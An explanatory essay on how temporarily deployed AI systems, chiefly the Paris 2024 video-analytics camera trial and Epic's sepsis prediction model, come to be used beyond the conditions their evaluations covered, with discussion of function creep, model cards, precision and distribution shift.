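# AI systems introduced temporarily and then used beyond what they were tested for

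## What an evaluation covers and how use moves beyond it

Public authorities and companies often introduce an AI system temporarily, to handle an emergency, run a trial or secure a single event, and then keep it and use it for other purposes. In April 2024 the RATP, which runs the Paris metro, used software from the French company Wintics on its station cameras during a Black Eyed Peas concert. In the summer of 2026 a French law allowed the same kind of software to be used around buildings and places open to the public, even when there is no concert.

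This software, known as video analytics, flags chosen events in camera footage, such as an abandoned bag or an overly dense crowd, and staff then check the footage and act. The concert was a temporary deployment, a use that an authority permits or announces for a limited time. Such a deployment can continue after the event it was meant for without anyone acting in bad faith. The cameras are already installed, staff know how to use the system, parliament can renew the permission, and there are test results to cite in favour of renewal. How well those results apply to the new use depends on what the tests covered.

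### The conditions behind a test result

The evaluated scope of a test is the set of conditions its result applies to: the system's version and settings, the place, the people in view, the operators, the purpose and the period. When one of these changes, the result no longer supports a claim about the system in use. The system may still work, perhaps better than before, but finding out requires another test.

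The tested version of the Paris software is easy to identify. The trial's official evaluation report, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), explains that the state had ruled out products that keep learning in use. The supplier trained the software beforehand on short video clips, and its performance stayed fixed after delivery. The results therefore apply only to that release, and an update or a competitor's product needs its own evaluation. The 2026 law permits algorithmic processing of camera images in general, regardless of who sells the software. Of the three companies that came first in the trial's regional contracts, one never ran its product. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net points out in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that nobody yet knows which companies will supply the software for wider use.

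Settings are easier to change than the software version and harder for outsiders to see. For each camera, staff draw a zone in the picture and choose a threshold, which for crowds is the number of people in the zone or per square metre above which the software raises an alert. The Comité d'évaluation found that results depended on how well staff did this calibration. The national railway, SNCF, at first spent nearly two weeks on it for events lasting one to three days, while Cannes had four days before its film festival. Suppose staff later tire of the alerts and raise the crowd threshold. The same software would then raise fewer alerts and miss more crowds, and nobody would have measured how many.

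The same image can mean different things in different places. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, the police used the software to monitor a river bank closed to the public, so anyone there warranted an alert. The area in front of a town hall may have no such zone. The people in one place can also change. A concert crowd passes through a station in two waves, but on an ordinary weekday the same cameras record commuters with suitcases, school classes and perhaps someone asleep on the floor. Software built to detect falls may flag the sleeping person. Researchers call this kind of difference between test data and the data encountered in use "distribution shift".

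The operators belong on the list because an alert is useless until someone deals with it. The Paris software did not mark which part of the image had triggered an alert, so staff had to find the cause themselves, and SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the benefit depended on having enough people to handle the alerts. A change of conditions can also make a system more useful rather than less. The Comité found, contrary to lawmakers' expectations, that the software was less useful during the Games than at everyday events, because the Olympic sites were already full of police.

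A change of purpose can make an evaluation result invalid even if the images the system analyses stay the same. Suppose software sends an alert when a person is in a closed part of a station. If the purpose is safety, an alert about someone who wandered in by mistake is correct. That alert becomes a false one if the transport operator starts using the system to catch fare dodgers, so the software's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) falls.

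The evaluation took about nine months, mostly spent calibrating the software and scaling up its use, and most individual deployments lasted days. According to La Quadrature du Net, the new law allows three-month authorisations that can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. Over that time, the light changes with the seasons, cameras get knocked out of position, and staff learn which alerts they can ignore.

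The Comité d'évaluation confined its findings to the systems tested in the trial and named their likely use outside the Olympic context as one of its difficulties. Lawmakers supporting an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, went further. They argued in July 2026 that the trial had shown the tools' operational value in large gatherings, and that this positive record justified extending them to permanent places. Even if the record were as good as they thought, it would cover only gatherings, and permanent use would change the place, the people and the period all at once.

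### Emergencies, pilots and events

Temporary deployments come about in three ways, which differ in what anyone tests and in who should decide when the time is up.

In an emergency, an authority introduces a system because waiting seems worse than being wrong. Testing tends to cover only whether the system runs and can reach enough people quickly. Any comparison with doing nothing comes late, if at all. Whoever declared the emergency decides when to stop using the system, often through a sunset clause, which ends the permission on a set date unless someone renews it.

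A pilot is meant to answer a question so that the body that ordered it can decide what to do next. For example, the version of the French security bill that returned to the upper house in July, the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), would for three years let police use software to detect suspicious vehicle movements in number-plate records. In the last six months of that period, parliament and the data protection authority must receive a report that covers, among other things, how many movements the software detected and how many investigations followed. But a pilot may not produce a clear answer. Senators who reviewed the Paris trial for the Sénat judged its results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it, and saw several reasons to prolong the trial. The evaluators had left that choice to the politicians. Inconclusive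 results thus become a reason to extend a pilot, and the system stays in use meanwhile.

When an AI system is introduced for an event, the test beforehand is a rehearsal to establish whether the system will be ready on the day. *France runs AI surveillance tests at concerts ahead of Olympic deployment* (Biometric Update, 2024) reports that the French authorities tried six cameras at two Depeche Mode concerts in March 2024. Later in the trial, the Paris police ran about 190 in a single test. The equipment and contracts remain in place after an event unless someone has the job of ordering their removal, and often nobody is due to make any decision because the end of the event seems to settle the matter.

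The Paris cameras combine features of a pilot, an event deployment and an emergency measure. Legally they were a pilot, with an evaluation and an end date. They were introduced for an event, which kept the tests short and tied them to concerts and matches. The extension now also covers places at risk because of exceptional circumstances, as an emergency measure would.

### Function creep

Function creep is the usual name for the gradual spread of a system to purposes other than the one for which people accepted it. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise something, that nobody had written a paper on what it meant, and that authors assumed readers would know. Koops also asked why a gradual expansion of functions should be a concern at all, since useful things acquire new uses all the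 time.

He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". The proper activity is what the system is there to do. A change is transformative if it makes that activity different in kind, and imperceptible if it happens in steps that each look like more of the same. Ordinary innovation is either not transformative or not imperceptible. A new release that misses fewer abandoned bags does the same job better. A transport operator that announces a wholly new use for its cameras, and argues for it in public, changes the job openly.

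The moral claim lies in the word "therewith". The change is open to challenge because it was transformative and went unnoticed, so the debate a new function would normally have faced never took place. That debate might well have ended in approval. Koops uses argumentation theory, the study of how people argue, to describe what speakers do when they call something function creep. They point out that a change that looks linear is not, and they call for the missing debate without settling whether the change is acceptable.

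Whether the French extension counts as a change of use depends heavily on what "transformative" means. Supporters of a second amendment in the Assemblée nationale stressed that the permitted purposes, preventing terrorism and serious harm to people, stayed strictly the same. La Quadrature du Net sees a strategy of small steps that installs the technology while preventing any real public debate. Parliament did vote on each step, so "imperceptible" describes the combined change better than any single step. In 2023, lawmakers approved the software as an experiment for exceptional events. They did not vote on standing surveillance of the places on a minister's list, and by 2026 that choice looked like changing a date and adding a category.

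An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, objects that this way of talking treats creep as the exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and that creep is their "modus operandi", a product of politics as much as of technical flexibility. This is a sensible prediction and a reason to set limits before installation rather than complain afterwards, but it is less convincing as a criticism of Koops. The essay cites his definition as an example of attributing creep to the technical properties of systems, yet "proper activity" refers to what people have accepted, and his analysis includes policy spillovers and slippery slopes. If all algorithmic systems creep, someone still has to decide which changes call for a debate, and his definition helps with that.

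### Two separate complaints

Critics of extended use often make two complaints together, though either can be true without the other: the system may not work in the new use, and nobody with the authority to approve that use has done so.

The French law of 2026 allows the software to be used with cameras around permanent sites, although the trial had tested it at events. That wider use does have legal authority, since parliament voted for it and the constitutional court let nearly all of the law stand. Legal authority was the obstacle for Veesion, a French company whose software monitors shoppers for gestures that suggest theft. In June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, refused Veesion's request for relief against an official letter finding the product unlawful. According to the judge's reasoning, which the Comité d'évaluation reproduces, the law of 2023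 allowed such analysis only to secure events exposed to security risks, not to catch shoplifters. The software's accuracy played no part in the decision. In July 2026 the lower house tried to add theft in shops as a permitted purpose, but a joint committee of the two houses removed the clause. Shops continue to install the software, according to La Quadrature du Net.

Complaints about a detector's accuracy and complaints about the authority to use it also need different remedies. Voting to approve a detector doesn't make it more accurate, and a better test doesn't show that people have consented to its use. Officials who cite a good evaluation when asked about their authority haven't answered the question. Campaigners who base their case on false alarms should expect to lose it when the software improves, which it probably will.

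### Writing the limits down

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every model come with a short document, called a model card, stating among other things what the model was built for, who its makers expected to use it, and which uses are out of scope. The out-of-scope section was meant to cover related contexts in which users might be tempted to try the model. For example, one card might warn against using the model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while another might restrict the model to black-and-white images and refer users with colour photographs to a different one. The proposed card had nine sections, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts, and the 2018 paper included two example cards, for a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

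A model card can cover part of the evaluated scope, mainly the version, the purpose, and the kinds of people and input in the test. Its author writes it before anyone has installed the model, so cannot know what threshold a railway will set on a given camera, who will answer the alerts, or for how many years.

The form has survived, though its meaning has shifted somewhat. *Building Trust* (2024), a proposal on AI security, objects that "intended use" covers who and what but not how, and suggests adding a field called scope. This field would exclude known problems that the producer cannot or does not intend to fix, such as attacks through malicious prompts on a language model with no protections. In 2018 the phrase "out of scope" warned users where a model might fail, but in this proposal it also marks hazards that people need not report. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using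 an LLM* (August 2026) still has the out-of-scope field, with instructions to list likely misuses and suggest better-suited models, but a language model now fills it in. This should leave fewer fields blank, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tested the limits that the language model writes down.

A card does not bind anyone to the limits it states. A limit has force only if someone can withhold or withdraw something when it is broken. Two arrangements commonly provide this, and they are easy to confuse because people call both of them licences. A permit is a public authority's permission to operate a system, and an operator who breaks its conditions answers to the state. Licence terms are the conditions a supplier sets on the use of its software or model. An operator who breaks them answers to the supplier, which may choose not to enforce them so that it keeps the customer.

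A supplier's agreement to a use does not establish that the use is legally authorised, or the reverse. The Comité d'évaluation found signs that companies that had lost the Paris tender were still offering unlawful video analytics to local authorities. The department of Loire-Atlantique installed such a system on the Saint-Nazaire bridge in June 2023, and went to court when the state's local representative opposed its authorisation. The supplier evidently had no objection, but the department lacked a permit.

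Permits can also be quite specific about conditions of use. Under the July 2026 text of the Sénat bill, each authorisation for video analytics must name the event or building, give reasons and set a duration, and the authorities must suspend it once the conditions for granting it no longer hold. The authorisation need not name a software version or a threshold. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Paris police also needed permission from the regional authority that manages the site, because they wanted to put up camera masts in a protected natural area. The authority agreed on condition that the police remove their installations when the trial ended.

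## Why a test result may not hold in a new setting

Even if a permit named the software version and the threshold, and the operator kept to both, the share of correct alerts could still fall sharply at a new site, because the event that the software is meant to detect may be much rarer there. Rarer events would lower that share even if the software made no more mistakes per image than it did in the test.

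### Rare events and false alerts

A detector's precision depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real events that raise an alert. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one anyway. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real events. Together they give:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

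If a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate processes a million video clips, and 1 clip in 100 shows a real event, it catches 9,000 of the 10,000 events. It also raises false alerts on 1% of the other 990,000 clips, or 9,900 clips, so about 48% of its 18,900 alerts are correct. If the same detector processes a million clips from a quieter place, where only 1 clip in 10,000 shows a real event, it catches 90 of the 100 events and raises 9,999 false alerts, so about 0.9% of its alerts are correct.

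Staff who judged the system by its number of alerts might not notice much wrong, since that number falls by only a little under half. They could discover the problem by recording what each alert turned out to be. An evaluator needs some events to occur in order to measure performance, which is a reason to test where they are frequent or to stage them. Precision in such a test will probably be higher than on an ordinary weekday.

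### Moving the threshold

Sensitivity and the false positive rate depend on the threshold. In an invented example, software scores each of 1,000 clips from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to show an abandoned bag. Ten clips do show one, and they score 95, 91, 88, 84, 79, 72, 66, 58, 47 and 31. Of the other 990, 3 score at least 80, 21 at least 60, and 81 at least 40.

| Threshold | Bags found | Bags missed | False alerts | Precision |
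|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 57% |
| 60 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 25% |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 10% |

A station with two guards on duty might reasonably choose a threshold of 80, and an airport worried about bombs might choose 40. But a salesperson who quotes the 90% detection rate from the bottom row alongside the 57% precision from the top row is combining results that the system can't achieve at the same threshold. Police forces also choose a threshold when they decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

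Researchers often compare models using the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require picking a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Prevalence doesn't affect AUC, so the detector in the worked example would have the same AUC at both sites, even though its precision would be 48% at one and 0.9% at the other. A high AUC therefore means that the model ranks cases well, but a buyer can learn very little from it about how many alerts will be worth answering.

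### Three kinds of distribution shift

The detector's error rates often change in a new setting because the new data differ from the test data in ways that affect the model's accuracy. So far we have assumed that the error rates stay the same.

A system's inputs may change in a new setting even when what it has to detect stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learned to detect hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays and reached an AUC of 0.78 on held-out images. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, recent falls and similar traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details such as the make of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent performance seems to have come from circumstances that another hospital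 might not share. Even a move to better equipment can cause problems, because a model that learned from sloppy measurements can do worse on careful ones.

A test's precision, the share of its positive results that are correct, can change in a new setting because the event it detects may be rarer or more common there. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 76% at the cancer centres and 50% at the others.

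The relation between input and outcome may also change, so that the same readings no longer predict the same outcome. This happened with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Patients had become older and more of them had had recent heart attacks, which raised the predictions, while surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUC showed no steady decline, so the model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but it increasingly overestimated how many would die.

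An operator can detect changed inputs without knowing any true outcomes by comparing features of the new and old data, such as image brightness, patients' ages and scanner types. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study on retinal photographs, found that effective tools exist for detecting such changes. These tools can show that the data have changed, but the operator still has to find out whether the change has reduced accuracy.

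A change in how often real events occur sometimes shows up in the alert rate. If the error rates have not changed, prevalence equals (alert rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate). With the detector from the worked example, an alert rate of 1.89% implies about 1 real event in 100. When events are rare, however, a small change in the false positive rate can make this estimate badly wrong. If the true prevalence is 1 in 10,000 and the false positive rate has risen unnoticed from 1% to 1.1%, the formula gives about 1 in 800, which is twelve times too high.

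A change in how inputs relate to outcomes generally stays hidden until someone checks the outcomes. Anyone watching only EuroSCORE's inputs would have concluded that heart surgery was becoming more dangerous. Checking outcomes takes labour because people have to label new cases at intervals, as *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out. Staff who answer alerts do some of this checking as they work, because they learn which alerts were false, but they don't learn what the system missed unless someone also reviews cases that raised no alert.

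### A sepsis model in many hospitals

The best-documented example is a model used in American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early but often struggle to recognise. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes.

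Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these, a sensitivity of 33%, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 12% of alerts were correct and the AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

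The researchers attributed that gap to differences in how the two analyses measured performance, not to the model working less well in a new setting. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in federal quality measures and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counted as sepsis and when it began.

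The timing of the model's warnings matters because hospitals buy early warning systems to catch illness early. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests. An order for a blood test is a sign that a doctor already suspects something, so the model may have been alerting doctors to what they already suspected.

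Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. Between the third week before that case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

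In April 2020, after nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained of too many sepsis alerts, the committee that oversees clinical AI there decided to switch them off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the committee's chair, calls the alerts spurious and says the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, because a fever in April 2020 often meant a virus. But the alert counts can't confirm it, because Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which by itself would raise the share with alerts. The total number of alerts also rose, which suggests that many very ill people had arrived and that some of the alerts may have been right. Either way, Michigan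 had good reason to switch the model off, since nurses in an overwhelmed hospital couldn't answer every alert.

These results are for the first version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a second version, built with a different method and adjusted to each hospital's own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. It outperformed the first version at every site and every threshold, and kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

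The same study contains cleaner evidence on transfer than the 2021 comparison with Epic's figures. The first version kept running silently, so the researchers could evaluate one fixed model at four places using a single definition of sepsis. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so location and patient mix evidently affect performance a great deal, even when the definition stays the same.

The second version varied less, but a threshold set at one hospital still couldn't be used at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At that sensitivity, precision ranged from 13% to 26%. Michigan's 13% follows from the formula, given 4.1% prevalence, 60% sensitivity and a 17% false positive rate. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis was less than half as common, which alone would have lowered precision, but precision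 was higher, at 20%, because the false positive rate was only 4%.

A sepsis model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial in Massachusetts, in which the second version of the model scored 198,494 encounters but clinicians did not see the scores. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition hospitals use for federal quality reporting and 0.89 under the definition on which the model had been trained. But at thresholds chosen to balance misses and false alerts, precision was lower under the quality-reporting definition (6.8% against 11.4%), because that definition counts fewer than half as many cases. The trial also leaves some doubt about whether the model can identify sepsis before doctors suspect it. Accuracy held up on scores from before the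 first antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUC fell to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactic acid test, another common sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

Epic said that as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second.

### Tests support claims

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity belongs to a claim that someone makes based on a test, so the same result can support one claim and fail to support another. They borrow the idea from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". By this account, the question of whether Epic's original evaluation was valid is incomplete unless it specifies the claim being made.

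One method for judging a claim based on a test starts with identifying what the claim is about and checking whether the test measured that. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, since reasoning involves a great deal that the olympiad doesn't test. The more a claim differs from what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

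Two of the gaps that Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish are easy to confuse. If a test measured one thing and the claim is about another, the claimant has to show that the first predicts the second, which they call criterion validity. If the claim is about the same thing in a different setting, the claimant has to show that the result generalises, which they call external validity. Epic's figures supported a claim about sepsis that clinicians had already recognised and billed for. Using them to promise a warning before the doctor notices was a problem of criterion validity, and testing at more hospitals would not have fixed it. The spread in the first version's results, from 0.65 to 0.84, is a problem of external validity, which testing at more hospitals does help with.

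Salaudeen and colleagues add that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't suit the context. Under their approach, an imperfect test can still support a narrow claim, much like the stated use for which a regulator approves a medical device. For example, a trial may show that one release of camera software, at one setting, found crowds at concerts, even if it can't show that the software works in town squares.

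### When a result can carry over

Some systems do remain accurate in a new setting. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model built by Duke University's health system, on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of another organisation, Summa Health. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, on data from 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, calls such results uncommon among these models. In radiology, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a survey of 86 algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data, but just under a quarter lost 0.1 of AUC or more.

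Retesting also takes more time and labor than its advocates tend to admit. The Massachusetts trial included small rural hospitals that together saw 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the definition used to train the model, and only 19 under the one used for federal quality reporting. One such hospital would need a long time to collect enough cases for a firm result. For an event that occurs once in 10,000 clips, someone would have to label about a million clips to find a hundred examples. Delaying an update can also harm patients. A rule requiring a full new trial before any update would have kept hospitals on Epic's first version for longer, and the second version was better everywhere anyone compared them.

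Researchers disagree about where to focus testing. Van Calster and colleagues want more studies across many places, so that users can see how much performance varies. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, think a universal model is the wrong goal and that each hospital should test a model before using it and at intervals afterward. They suggest running the system silently at first, and argue that even a small amount of local data helps. The two proposals are more compatible than they seem, because evidence from many places shows how much local testing a new hospital needs.

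Researchers tested a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries and found an average AUC of 0.77. Van Calster and colleagues also give the range to expect in a new place, 0.63 to 0.87, which is more useful than the average. The model was far less reliable at predicting the number of deaths, which could range from about a quarter of its prediction to nearly double. A hospital that only wanted to rank patients might accept an AUC of 0.63, but one that wanted to plan beds from the predicted deaths should not rely on the model without testing it locally. Applying the result to a new place is reasonable if even the worst performance in the range is good enough for the purpose and the place resembles those in the study.

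The right amount of evidence depends on what has changed and how much harm a mistake would do. If only the frequency of the event differs, the operator can put the new prevalence into the formula and see whether staff could cope with the alerts. If the cameras or scanners are new, the operator needs to test the system on a labelled sample from them, at the threshold planned for use. If the event itself means something different, because of a new disease or a new purpose, old results help little and someone has to collect outcomes in the new setting. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* likewise argues that validation should match the scope and consequences of use, and that no single minimum suits every case.

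Such evidence is easiest to collect before people come to depend on the system. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model side by side without showing alerts to clinicians, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. Once alerts are live, they can change the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. A doctor who sees an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the model look better. If prompt treatment prevents the illness, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

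## The Paris 2024 camera trial and its extensions

French lawmakers tried to collect evidence on video analytics before the police and transport operators came to depend on it. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Games allowed the software as an experiment until 31 March 2025 and required an evaluation. The law came a little late, since transport operators and local councils had already been using such software on uncertain legal ground, according to *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, by the senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025). In July 2022 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, had called on parliament to step in. In its view, software that looks for suspicious behaviour changes the nature of street surveillance as well as its extent.

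The 2023 law allowed the software to be used only to secure sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people because of their size or circumstances. A decree in August 2023 listed the eight things the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in a forbidden zone, someone on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. It could analyse images from event venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them. Only the police, the gendarmerie, fire services, municipal police and the security staff of SNCF and RATP could use it.

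The law banned face recognition, any other use of biometric data, and any link to other files of personal data. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each deployment, for a month at a time.

The interior ministry then narrowed the trial further by dropping drones, which the law allowed, and by choosing the software for the users. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP got software from Wintics, while the city of Cannes got it from another French company, Videtics. Most of the evidence from the trial is therefore about one supplier's software.

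Staff calibrated each camera's zone and threshold over several rounds, checking what the software flagged and asking the supplier for corrections. A zone drawn slightly too wide at the end of a platform would make the software report ordinary passengers as intruders all day. An interior ministry official had to supervise the whole process, and users told the senators that this left them too little time. The Comité d'évaluation also found that the software behaved differently in real conditions than it had during programming.

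By its end, the trial had included 47 deployments, covering about 30 events and 70 places, with about 800 cameras. The software ran for 29 days during the Olympic and Paralympic Games, but other events rarely lasted more than two or three days. The trial cost about €0.9 million in total.

### Results by use

The software was fairly good at detecting people or vehicles in a forbidden zone, movement in the wrong direction, and overcrowding. These are the simplest tasks on the list, since the software only has to find people or vehicles and then locate them, tell which way they are going or count them. It produced too few alerts about crowd movements for anyone to judge its performance. Results were uneven for abandoned objects and for weapons, though only Cannes tested weapon detection. The Comité d'évaluation called performance very unsatisfactory for fires and for people lying on the ground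 after a fall.

The Comité rated detections of intrusion and direction of travel as the most useful to staff. The software detected overcrowding fairly well, but the Comité rated the operational value of this as limited so far, presumably because officers outside a full stadium can already see that it is crowded.

The Comité's counts for the railway and the metro show how far apart accuracy and usefulness can be.

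| Operator and use | Alerts | False | Relevant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 168 | 21 | at most 38% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 151 | 2 | 22% |
| RATP, intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 11 | 79% |

About four in five of RATP's intrusion alerts were correct, but only 11 alerts, or about 1 in 140, were relevant to security. Most of the people whom the software correctly found in closed areas may have been harmless, such as cleaners or passengers who had taken a wrong turn. More than half of SNCF's alerts for abandoned objects were wrong, but about 1 in 13 was relevant. A guard who had to choose between the two sets of alerts might well prefer SNCF's, even though they were less accurate.

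Some places had too few alerts, but at the Cannes film festival in May 2024 the software raised 37,194, and none of them required an officer to go to the scene. If the software ran day and night for the festival's 12 days, it raised an alert about every 28 seconds. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken someone more than 100 hours.

During the trial, very few alerts led to an intervention on the ground. Dumont and de La Gontrie count one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, mostly for intrusions. The senators warn against using interventions as the only measure, because an alert can also help an operator who checks the screen and sees that all is well. That reassurance has some value, but much less if the alert itself raised the concern.

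### What nobody measured

All of these counts start from alerts, so they leave out events the software missed. To count missed abandoned bags, for example, the operators would have had to watch hours of footage, or plant bags and count how many the software found. They rarely did either. So for most uses nobody knows the software's sensitivity, the share of real events it detects. Without that figure, nobody can use the precision formula to predict how the software would perform where real events are rarer.

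The gap also makes it hard to compare operators, since one that set a high threshold could report better precision while missing most bags. It was also sometimes unclear which alerts were false. One operator might record an alert as correct because a suitcase was unattended, while another might record it as false because the owner was buying coffee ten metres away. The SNCF and RATP figures for abandoned objects may differ partly for reasons like this, and partly because the two networks had set up their cameras differently.

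In April 2024, three months before the Olympics, senators Agnès Canayer and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie wrote, in a passage that the Comité d'évaluation quotes, that the evaluation must be more than a procedural formality and needed a rigorous framework for recording successes and failures. The Games were the trial's biggest deployment and the occasion for which parliament had passed the law, but they went ahead without such a framework, and the Paris police kept no statistics on how the software performed.

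Staff had also calibrated the cameras in good weather. Later deployments included New Year's Eve in Paris and Christmas markets, when it gets dark early, it often rains, and people wear heavier clothes. The trial can't show how much difference this made, because nobody compared the same cameras in both conditions.

Heavy policing is the hardest of these limits to correct for, because officers made the software less useful during the Games both by deterring trouble and by spotting it first. The low number of interventions is not a fair argument for abolishing the software, because the same alert might have been the only warning on an ordinary night with few staff.

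Supporters of the software can't assume that it would be more useful outside the Games, either. An ordinary station has fewer officers to notice an incident, but it also has fewer to send when the software reports one. Fewer people watch the screens, and real incidents are probably rarer than at a packed venue, so a smaller share of alerts would be correct. Running the software for several months in a normally staffed station, and recording every alert and a sample of the incidents it missed, would have tested whether it was more or less useful there.

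### A political choice on thin evidence

The law had set up the Comité d'évaluation only to assess one trial, so the committee left politicians to choose between ending, extending and keeping the system. This restraint was justified because even perfect counts could not determine how much automated surveillance people should accept in a public place. The committee's membership was another reason for caution, since it had an independent chair and included members of parliament, but the services using the software also took part and had a clear preference.

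The committee concluded that the trial, as it stood, did not infringe public liberties in its design or in the way the operators ran it. Dumont and de La Gontrie cite this finding among their reasons for an extension. The finding concerns a system confined to events, with monthly authorisations, and doesn't automatically cover software that runs around a building for years. The committee also discussed fears that the trial was a first step towards more intrusive systems.

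The data protection authority, the CNIL, carried out six checks during the Games and three afterwards. Its files were still open when the senators reported, but it told them that the operators had generally kept to the permitted uses. In the one known breach of procedure, the Paris police published the order authorising the software five days after they had started using it for the Olympics. The public hardly reacted, but the committee doubted that this meant consent, because it found that people had been poorly informed.

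Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too thin to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it. They blamed the conditions of the trial: two products, short deployments, rushed calibration, extra police and weak measurement. They recommended finishing the experiment properly, with better staff training, better public information and a clearer evaluation. But they also suggested extending it beyond sporting, recreational and cultural events, and raised the possibility of a longer list of uses.

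All four users wanted to keep the software, or at least to continue testing it. They argued that the trial had hardly tested it, because cameras take time to calibrate, staff take time to learn which alerts matter, and a three-day event ends before either is done. The Comité d'évaluation agreed that the benefit depended on running the software for long enough, and found that staff generally trusted it and had high expectations of it.

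In June 2026, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues proposed an amendment (*Amendement n°CL318*, 2026) to delete a further extension, arguing that the evaluation had shown the software to be ineffective. When the full Assemblée nationale debated the issue, Socialist deputies again argued that the trial's results were now known. La Quadrature du Net also objects to calling the system an experiment when parliament keeps renewing it.

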